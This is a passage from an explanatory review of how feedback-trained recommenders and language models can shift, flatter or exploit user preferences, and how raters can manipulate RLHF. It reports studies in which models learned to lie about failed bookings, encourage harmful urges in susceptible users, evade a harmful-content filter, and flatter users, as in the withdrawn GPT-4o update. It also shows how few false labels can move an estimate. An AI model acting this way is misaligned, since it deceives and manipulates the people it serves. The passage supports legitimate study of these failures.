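The theorem assumes that the system counts every step equally, whereas many reinforcement learning algorithms give later rewards less weight. If each step counted 1 per cent less than the one before, the extra points would never add up to more than 99, so they would never make up for the 1,000 points lost. The theorem also doesn't imply that the influence is harmful, since a trainer that made someone permanently fond of exercise could meet its conditions.

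### Why planning less far ahead can reward it too

With clickbait, it is the short horizon that rewards harmful influence. Suppose a trusting reader gives a feed 5 points for ordinary news and 7 for a misleading headline, but the misleading headline leaves them disillusioned. A disillusioned reader gives 2 points for news, which restores their trust, and 1 for another misleading headline.

| How the feed plans | What it shows | Points over ten steps |
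|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Misleading headlines and news in turn | 45 |
| Two steps ahead, with a new plan at every step | News every time | 50 |
| All ten steps at once | News nine times, then a misleading headline | 52 |

The feed that plans only one step at a time keeps damaging the reader's trust and scores lowest, even by its own measure. The feed that plans all ten steps shows clickbait at the end, when no later steps remain in which lost trust could lower its score. A feed that always plans one step past the current choice never reaches that point.

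Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to addict users, since that strategy takes time to work. In one of their constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and not worthwhile with two to five. It is the best plan with six to fifteen steps, but is not worthwhile with sixteen or more.

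A system may also optimise over a longer horizon than it appears to, even if it chooses one video at a time. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 recommender, which aimed to maximise a user's watch time over a whole session. Such a system picks the video with the highest predicted total watch time for the session, and that total depends on the later videos, which the system also picks. Each time the developer retrains it on new sessions, the predictions reflect its improved later choices, and the next version improves on them again. With accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the policy that planning the whole session would produce. Carroll and colleagues caution that real predictions may not be that accurate and that users and content keep changing.

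Changing the horizon can therefore remove the incentive for one kind of influence if the developer knows when that influence's harms and benefits arrive, but it can't remove every incentive to influence users at once. Lengthening the horizon helps only when the harm eventually lowers the reward the system measures, so no length is enough if users come to enjoy what has harmed them.

### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

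A developer can try to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences and penalise it for those changes, instead of adjusting the horizon. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users.

The users chose items with probabilities that depended on their preferences, and gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with the items they expected to see. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around certain preferences, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users toward those preferences. A recommender that planned ahead to maximise engagement concentrated users' preferences in a single region, far from where they had started. A greedy recommender, which looked only one step ahead, had a similar but weaker effect. With random recommendations,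 preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way.

The penalised recommenders maximised a sum of three scores for the items users chose:

$$\hat r(u_t) + \hat r(u_0) + \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the engagement value of an item under a given set of preferences. The three terms use the user's current preferences $u_t$, their initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences they would have had by time $t$ with random recommendations. If an item appeals only to preferences the recommender has induced, it scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

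| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Greedy, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead for engagement scored highest on users' current preferences and lowest on the other two standards. Its items had a total value of about zero under users' initial preferences. The penalty worked as intended but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, although it is 30 per cent. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is also weak evidence that users were better off, because those recommenders were trained to maximise exactly that sum.

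These recommenders trained by interacting with simulated users. A real developer would want to avoid training on real people in this way if an untested recommender might harm them. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to imitate the users. They used 10,000 ten-step histories, holding back a quarter for testing. The histories recorded only the items shown and the choices made, so the network inferred preferences using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To try out a new recommender, they had the network predict a user's next choice, added that choice to the history and repeated.

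A penalised recommender trained on this imitation scored 15.52 with the simulated users, almost as high as the one trained directly on those users. The imitation also correctly gave the penalised recommenders higher sums than those trained only for engagement, but it overestimated the most manipulative one. This was the engagement-only recommender trained on the imitation, which received a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A developer who used the imitation to approve any recommender above a fixed score could therefore approve a harmful one.

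The simulation shows that a penalty can work if preferences change as the researchers assumed. They designed the environment to reward manipulation, so the results don't indicate how often real recommenders manipulate users. Different assumptions could change what counts as a safe shift. Under biased assimilation, for example, the third term would pull users towards the polarised views that random content produces. Carroll and colleagues mention two other approaches in their 2024 paper. Dean and Morgenstern suggest keeping preferences stationary, which risks the lock-in described in the previous section. Curmei and colleagues model how preferences change without saying which changes a recommender should cause.

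### Winning approval without changing preferences

A system can also raise its ratings without changing people's preferences. Suppose an assistant tells the café owner that the plan is brilliant, and the owner gives it a thumbs-up. The owner may value candour as much as ever but believe the praise, in which case the thumbs-up is a flattered rating. If months of praise made the owner prefer flattery even when they recognised it as flattery, their preference would have changed. Both cases add the same thumbs-up to the training data.

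Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a language model learns from such approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers in four kinds of conversation. They repeatedly trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones with the updated model.

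| Conversation | What the model learned to do | Why the simulated user approved |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it | The answer supports what they already want |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | They don't know that the booking failed |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | They try it and have a good experience |
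| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | The answer matches their opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Only the third kind of conversation involves anything close to a changed preference, and Williams and colleagues call its set-up unrealistic. In the other three, the model can gain approval by agreeing with users or deceiving them, without changing their preferences.

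The researchers then made only some users in the first kind of conversation susceptible, meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 per cent approval, one that encourages everyone gets 2 per cent, and only one that treats the two groups differently can reach 100 per cent. The harm is also easy to overlook, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users.

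Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety data, including comparisons from HH-RLHF, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

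All of these conversations lasted one or two turns, so the harm did not depend on long-term planning. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem about long horizons, and they included no real users. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled real people about whether answers were correct, but this is evidence that people's ratings were mistaken, not that their preferences changed.

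### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

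OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers.

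This is the developer's early assessment. Several things changed at once and it doesn't report their separate effects, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. But it shows that the kind of failure Williams and colleagues simulated is plausible in a widely used product.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on evidence similar to that used in training. In a small user trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, choices between answers, and how people used the product, and the results were favourable. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and launched the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

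*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This resembles the clickbait example, in which an answer pleases at first and disappoints later. A longer trial would help only if users came to dislike the flattery. If they grew to prefer it, their later ratings would be even more favourable.

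OpenAI's account does not report whether the update changed anyone's preferences, and a few days of use may have been too short for a lasting effect. A developer could test for one in a user trial by giving the flattering version to only one of two groups, then returning everyone to the same version. A month later, both groups would choose between the same pairs of answers, some flattering and some candid, without being told which model wrote them. If the group that had used the flattering version still chose flattery more often, its preferences had probably changed. If the groups chose alike, the update had probably raised ratings without changing preferences.

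## Manipulated feedback and fast adaptation

Some people give feedback in order to steer the learner, though the users whose ratings OpenAI used as a reward probably did not. A learner that adapts quickly to real changes in preference will also adapt quickly to faked ones. Vendors were manipulating recommender systems through feedback years before ChatGPT appeared, and *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found that a widely used method, which recommends what similar users liked, was highly susceptible to this.

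### Why raters misreport

Some raters exaggerate to give their real opinion more weight. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the example of a user who rates an answer 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their real view. If nine people rate an answer 5 and a tenth thinks it deserves 7, an honest rating makes the average 5.2, while a 10 makes it 5.5.

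Raters have less room to exaggerate when they make comparisons, but they still can. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that raters can manipulate RLHF by misreporting how strong their preferences are. Suppose half the raters would honestly choose the blunt café answer 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, so the pooled share is 50 per cent. If the first half choose it every time instead, the pooled share rises to 70 per cent.

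Manipulated feedback is hard to tell apart from careful feedback, since a rater who thinks longer may also answer more consistently. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define misreporting as answering according to false scores. They exclude changes to individual answers, partly because a rater might make them to correct random slips.

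Raters may also lie about options they don't care about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win across all comparisons.

Suppose six of ten raters rank the cautious café answer first, the blunt one second, and the flattering one last, while the other four put the blunt answer first and the cautious one second. If each rater compares every pair once, the cautious answer wins 16 comparisons and the blunt one wins 14. If the four falsely claim to prefer the flattering answer to the cautious one, the cautious answer drops to 12 wins and the blunt one comes first, although six of the ten raters prefer the cautious one.

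### How forgetting lowers the cost

Suppose raters supply 100 honest labels on the café question at each of 100 steps and choose the blunt answer 40 per cent of the time. An interested group then adds false votes for the blunt answer. If the honest labels have a total weight of $W$, the number $x$ of new false labels that moves the estimated share from $p$ to $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{pW+x}{W+x}=q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = W\,\frac{q-p}{1-q}$$

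Moving the estimate from 0.40 to 0.50 therefore takes false labels with one-fifth the total weight of the honest ones. When all data count equally, that is 2,000 false labels. A discount factor of 0.95 reduces the honest data's total weight to that of about 2,000 new labels, so 400 recent false labels are enough.

| Rule | Weight of the honest labels | False labels needed | Estimate 20 steps after they stop |
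|---|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | 10,000 | 2,000 | 49% |
| Sliding window of 39 steps | 3,900 | 780 | 50% |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 2,000 | 400 | 44% |
| Discount factor of 0.85 | 670 | 130 | 40% |

The window and the factor of 0.95 have the same sampling error, but shifting the window's estimate takes about twice as many false labels because the window gives the newest labels no extra weight. A group that could flip recent labels would need only half as many false labels as a group that adds new ones.

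With the training settings from the first section, this shift in the estimate raises the trained model's rate of blunt answers from 2 to 50 per cent.

Fast forgetting also discards the false labels sooner. The group has to keep adding about 20 labels a step to hold the estimate at 50 per cent, whatever the discount factor. Discounting therefore reduces the number of false labels needed to shift the estimate suddenly, but not the number needed to sustain the shift. But a model trained at the peak of the manipulation keeps the false preference until the developer retrains it.

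Manipulating a rare topic takes even fewer false labels. If a topic gets only two honest labels per step, a factor of 0.95 gives the honest labels a total weight of about 40, and eight false labels are enough.

### Fragile rankings

A few votes can change the top of Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003 per cent, swapped the top two models. In both votes, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

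A ranking can be fragile in this test even if everyone voted honestly. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changes the top team. A few results can decide first place when the leading scores are nearly tied. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the experts explain the difference. MT-bench also ranks only six models, which may leave larger gaps between their scores.

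Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred deliberately manipulated votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings.

A company can also raise its leaderboard score without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many models privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

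To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The gap is within the margins of error, which were about 20 points each way, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their average by chance.

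Private tests also give a company more data on what voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

### What carries over to reward models

Both papers concern rankings, where the leader changes as soon as one score passes another. By contrast, a small change in a reward model's scores changes its predictions only slightly. Near a tie, a change of 0.01 in the café score difference would move the trained model's rate of blunt answers from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

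Reward models do use the same Bradley-Terry formula, so a few labels can still reverse a close judgement. Selective testing also has a parallel, since a developer who trains many reward models and keeps the one that does best on a small test set will overestimate its accuracy.

Direct tests suggest that reward models can withstand a lot of random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. The average margin between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger.

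Coordinated raters, though, can change labels in one direction. Random swaps pull a share towards 50 per cent without crossing it, so swapping 20 per cent of the café labels at random moves the blunt share only from 0.40 to 0.44. By contrast, changing 10 per cent of all labels from cautious to blunt is enough for a tie.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need to add many false comparisons to a fixed dataset to manipulate RLHF. Discounting older data could weaken that protection by reducing the weight of the honest data.

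### Limits on each source

The simplest defence is to cap the weight of any one source. Suppose the developer uses a factor of 0.95 and limits each source to the weight of 20 new labels. A company that submits 400 false labels then raises the estimate from 40 per cent to only 40.6 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, it would have to pass as 20 separate sources, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the developer can tell sources apart.

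The same cap would apply to an organisation whose members had really changed their minds, so their 400 honest labels would also move the estimate by 0.6 points.

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami propose limiting each rater's influence and adjusting the limit as the rater builds a record. This discards some information from honest raters. According to a summary of their 2008 results by IGERT, an American graduate training programme, any recommender that resists $n$ false raters must in the worst case discard about $\log n$ information from each genuine one. Guarding against 1,000 false raters instead of 100 therefore increases this worst-case loss by about half.

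Developers can also weight people by the apparent quality of their answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) does this for unvetted users, using a signal based on known performance gaps between models. But a user who sincerely prefers the supposedly weaker model's style could look careless.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They see such inconsistency as a sign that the answers don't reflect genuine preferences. But someone who changed their mind halfway through the data collection would also look inconsistent, and the filter might remove them.

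### Waiting before following a change

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020) contrasts learners that track a "moving target" with learners that fake users can temporarily push away from a fixed target. At first, real change and manipulation can produce the same data. Waiting helps to tell them apart, because a group faking a change has to keep supplying false labels to sustain it.

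Suppose the developer keeps the factor of 0.95 but acts on a change only after the estimate has stayed at 50 per cent or above for ten more steps. The group then needs 600 false labels instead of 400. If the true share really jumped from 0.40 to 0.60, the estimate would reach 50 per cent after 14 steps, and the developer would act after 24.

The extra 200 labels are a modest deterrent. The delay is more useful if the developer uses it to ask randomly chosen raters to repeat anchor items, since false labels from anyone else can't affect those raters' answers. But a threshold can prevent the developer from ever responding to a minority. If a quarter of the people who preferred caution changed their minds, the share would settle at 0.55 and the developer would eventually respond, but if only a twelfth did, it would settle at 0.45 and the developer would never respond.

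### Losses that resist false labels

Robust losses reduce the effect of labels that look wrong. A common approach is to assume that each label had a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma$, the loss becomes

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma)\big]$$

Suppose the model scores the cautious answer 3 points above the blunt one, and a rater chooses the blunt one. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.95. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it falls to 0.26. This reduces the label's influence by almost three quarters, whether the label is false or an honest one from one of the first people to abandon a widely shared preference.

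*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that existing methods for fixed datasets mostly handle random noise. It proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of flipped preference labels, including those flipped deliberately.

No method fully eliminates the losses that corrupted feedback causes. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) studies learners that choose among options by trial and error, and proves that if such a learner performs as well as possible on clean data, its losses on corrupted data must grow in proportion to the amount of corruption.

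Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, separate the two costs for a learner that collects one comparison per round. With $K$ comparisons, at most $C$ of them flipped, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features, $\kappa$ depends on how scores translate into choices, and the learner aims to do well in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the penalty for flipped labels. They are equal when $C=\sqrt{\alpha K}$. For 10,000 comparisons, that means 100 flips if the learner cares about all outcomes equally ($\alpha=1$), but only about 32 if it cares about the worst tenth.

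Their method gives less weight to comparisons the learner is still uncertain about. In simulations of four kinds of attack, it consistently had lower regret than an unweighted version. The weighting could also slow learning when a new concern first appears, because the learner has seen few comparisons that involve it.

### Rules that reward honesty

A learning rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no rater cares about.

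Strategyproof rules also have a serious drawback. By a classic theorem about voting, such a rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues deduce that with $k$ raters, the raters' average benefit can be as low as $1/k$ of the best achievable.

They avoid this problem by allowing a small incentive to lie and assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates each rater's scores separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic scores consistent with the data. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

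Suppose seven of eleven raters give bluntness a score of −1 and four give it +1. The average is −0.27 and the median is −1. If the four raise their scores to +5, the average rises to +1.18 but the median doesn't change, whether they are exaggerating or have really come to care that much. If the other raters then change their minds one at a time, the median stays at −1 until six of the eleven favour bluntness.

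*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also settles for a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

Hao and Duan consider raters who give feedback week after week. These raters want the system to rely on their reports, whereas the raters Kleine Buening and colleagues study care about the resulting policy. In Hao and Duan's model, taking the median of the reports no longer encourages honesty, because raters do best by all reporting the same figure, even if none of them believes it.

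Their alternative is to compare each rater's predictions with what customers turn out to prefer. After each step, the rater's weight changes from $w$ to

$$w\,(1-\alpha \times \text{mean squared error})$$

where $\alpha$ is now a step size. A rater who believes that customers will prefer an answer with probability 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so exaggeration costs influence. The simulations used randomly generated preferences, and the rule relies on customers' feedback being honest.

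It can also penalise raters for being early. Suppose 40 per cent of customers prefer the blunt answer, and most raters report 0.40. With 100 raters and 100 steps, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.2. After 50 steps, a rater who reports 0.60 has about 65 per cent as much weight as the others, and one who reports 0.90 has 7 per cent. If the share of customers who prefer the blunt answer then rises to 60 per cent, the first rater, who reported that figure before the others, needs another 50 steps to regain equal weight.

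Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes for questions with no verifiable answer. The simplest schemes pay raters for agreeing with each other, so someone in a 10 per cent minority would be nine times as likely to be paid for siding with the majority as for answering honestly. Under Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, raters also predict the others' answers and earn more for giving answers that prove more common than predicted. If 10 per cent of raters now prefer bluntness and everyone expected 5 per cent, this early minority earns a bonus for saying so, but its answers still make up only a tenth of the training data.

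## Deciding which changes to follow

Even after a developer has ruled out tired raters, turnover and false votes, and knows that a person's preferences have really changed, the assistant must still decide whether to act on the new ones. For example, suppose Alice once asked her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and now she tells it to forget that and order a burger.

Alice's case is harder than an ordinary change of mind because she made the earlier request expecting moments like this. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, people can't use it to guard against temptations they foresee, but Alice can never change her mind if it always follows the earlier one.

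Several things could have led Alice to order the burger. She may be hungry at midnight and likely to regret it later. Her doctor may have told her that her test results are good and an occasional burger will do no harm. Or the assistant may have talked her out of her worries. In this last case, which Carroll and colleagues describe, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

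### Five tests

The simplest test is to wait and see whether the change lasts, which assumes that moods pass and values persist. This filters out midnight hunger, which is gone after breakfast. But the test would accept addictions, which also last, and Alice's contentment, which would last if her assistant kept soothing her. It also rejects harmless exceptions, such as eating a burger at a friend's birthday party.

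Another test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. It assumes that people can step back from a desire and judge it, as Alice might when she admits at midnight that she would rather not want the burger. But people reflect with whatever values they have at the time, so Bob, once he believes in conspiracy theories, would sincerely endorse his new outlook. People also adapt their preferences to the options available to them, a problem that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, takes from the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. For example, a woman whose family never let her study may say, even after long thought, that she does not want to.

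A learner could instead follow changes that come from better information or reasons. If people want things partly because of what they believe, correcting a false belief brings them closer to what they wanted all along. Under this test, the learner would follow a change prompted by the doctor's news. The test doesn't cover changes that involve no new information, such as those of someone who practises an art to learn to appreciate it, or who takes up a new way of life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls these genuine value changes, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. True information can also mislead, for example if an assistant showed Alice only the studies that make burgers look harmless.

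Another test rejects a change if whoever produced it gains from it, since they have a reason to use whatever works, honest or not. It rules out the change produced by the assistant that earns reward by soothing Alice. However, it also rules out a pupil's love of the piano when the teacher who encouraged it gains from it, and it allows the change when depression makes someone stop caring about their friends, because nobody gains from that.

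A change passes the last test if the earlier and later selves both accept how it came about. This differs from ParetoUD, one of the eight objectives discussed earlier, in which every self the system could produce judges the results and has a veto. A course of therapy that Charlie agreed to beforehand and was glad of afterwards passes, but Bob's conversion fails if the original Bob objects to it. The test is too strict for someone who grew up in a closed community, would never have agreed to meet outsiders, and is now grateful to have met them. It can also be too lenient. Alice might accept going from no burgers to one a month, later accept one a week, and later still accept one a day, although the original Alice would have rejected the whole sequence.

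Applied to the burger, the tests give these results:

| Test | Hungry at midnight | Good news from the doctor | Soothed by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change lasts | No | Yes | Yes |
| She endorses it on reflection | No | Yes | Yes |
| It came from better information | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody who gains produced it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both selves accept how it came about | No | Yes | No |

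A learner that used only the first two tests would treat the assistant's soothing the same way as the doctor's advice. Requiring a change to pass all five tests gives sensible answers here, but it would reject a love of the piano that came from paid lessons and practice. No one has shown that any fixed combination of the tests works in general.

### Why choices cannot settle the matter

All three histories end in the same order, so a learner cannot tell from the order which one took place. The kidney study has the same problem on a larger scale. Some participants' decision rules grew simpler over the sessions, and *Moral Change or Noise?* offers two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and saved effort by looking only at the features they cared about most, in which case a learner should arguably follow their earlier, fuller deliberation. Or they may have worked out what they thought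 by making the choices, in which case the learner should follow the later rule.

Suppose a tired participant and a settled one both look only at years of life gained, and both pick the patient who would gain more 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{settled}\mid\text{choices})}{P(\text{tired}\mid\text{choices})}=\frac{P(\text{settled})}{P(\text{tired})}\times\frac{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{settled})}{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{tired})}$$

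The last fraction is 1 whatever the participant chooses, so after 60 comparisons or 60,000 the odds are the same as at the start.

The timing of the choices can help a little in telling tired participants from those whose preferences have settled. Sessions were up to three days apart, so participants could rest between them. A tired participant's rule should therefore become more complex again at the start of each session, while a settled participant's should stay simple. But boredom with the study might persist between sessions, and even a rested participant could have simplified their rule either because they had decided what matters or because they had stopped taking the question seriously.

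People whose rules stayed complex are no easier to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests showing them more cases and following the preferences they eventually form. Or they may think such a decision deserves considering every factor. A developer could then follow their current preferences and point out where their answers conflict.

The study did ask for some reasons, but only at the end of the last session, when participants who had finished all five sessions ranked the features and described their strategy. A single description can't show whether someone's reasons changed. Asking the same questions after the first session would have allowed a comparison.

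Better records of behaviour would not settle the moral question of whether a change is education or corruption, because both can produce the same scores, as they did for Bob and Diana. Suppose a conversation changes Alice's scores so that refusal goes from 5 points above a burger to 5 points below it. Most people would call this education if the doctor held the conversation, but corruption if the assistant held it to raise its own reward.

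A developer could record whether the conversation was honest, or whether Alice could have ended it, but someone would have to decide what counts as honest.

### Process, weights and the role of an assistant

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by the AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on what the person ends up valuing. In one of Ammann's examples, a person suspects that there is more to jazz than they can hear and spends weeks listening to it. In another, a person comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Both end up loving jazz, but only the first person directed the process and could have stopped it at any point. Someone who acquires the taste because a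 recommender system keeps showing them jazz videos falls somewhere in between.

Being able to stop offers little protection, though, if the process removes the wish to stop. Alice could have switched off the soothing assistant on any day, but each day it made her feel better. The criterion also counts against a clinic that holds addicts to a promise not to leave for a week, even if they are grateful before and after. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that needs testing against such cases, and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

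The warning about preventing change matters just as much, because sticking with a user's old preferences is not always safe. For example, an assistant that suggests hobbies based only on a user's known tastes may keep them from finding new ones.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes a way to weigh the values of past, present and future selves in decisions that will change the values of the person making them, such as whether to adopt a child or emigrate. Selves whose values are closer to the present ones get more weight. Past selves also have a claim to weight if the present self is benefiting from their sacrifices.

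Suppose the earlier Alice rates refusing a burger 6 points above eating it, and the present Alice rates eating it 4 points above refusing. Refusing has the higher weighted score if the earlier Alice gets more than 40 per cent of the weight. She might deserve that much weight if her months of self-denial produced the present Alice's good health.

The weights do not depend on whether a change came about honestly, so slow manipulation that leaves someone similar to their old self from month to month would hardly change the weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that dividing a person into time slices ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot adequately predict how an experience such as parenthood will change what they value. In Pettigrew's defence, the theory is about people making their own choices, not about an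 assistant that assigns weights to Alice's selves and overrules her.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of its role, as a good human assistant would, rather than to satisfy preferences. The paper points out that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would like it themselves. On this account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person values and does not pretend to know which option is better when the choice is hard. It leaves room for the person's values to grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, and it neither manipulates nor restricts them.

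This lets the developer judge the assistant's conduct without first picking the right Alice. The soothing would be wrong by this standard, however satisfied she became. But two parts of the ideal conflict in the burger case. A person's values can take priority over an immediate request, but the assistant should also respect the person's autonomy. The paper leaves the exact standards for society to decide. Those standards will change too, so a developer who trains on people's judgements of good assistance still has to decide which changes in those judgements to follow.

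### Asking people which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had members of the public judge changes from one value to another. The paper rejects averaging people's values because people learn what matters to them over time, and an average would discard what those who have learned most could contribute.

In their scheme, a value is a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend checks that it is open for practical reasons, but looks for a quiet table because they value intimacy. Value A is wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This may be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because A balances B against other values.

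The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried. The rest of the process took four steps:

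1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant gave a slogan, it could ask what good the slogan protected, or for a story from their own life.
2. It wrote the resulting value on a card, which the participant could edit. In all, 97 per cent of participants got as far as a card.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
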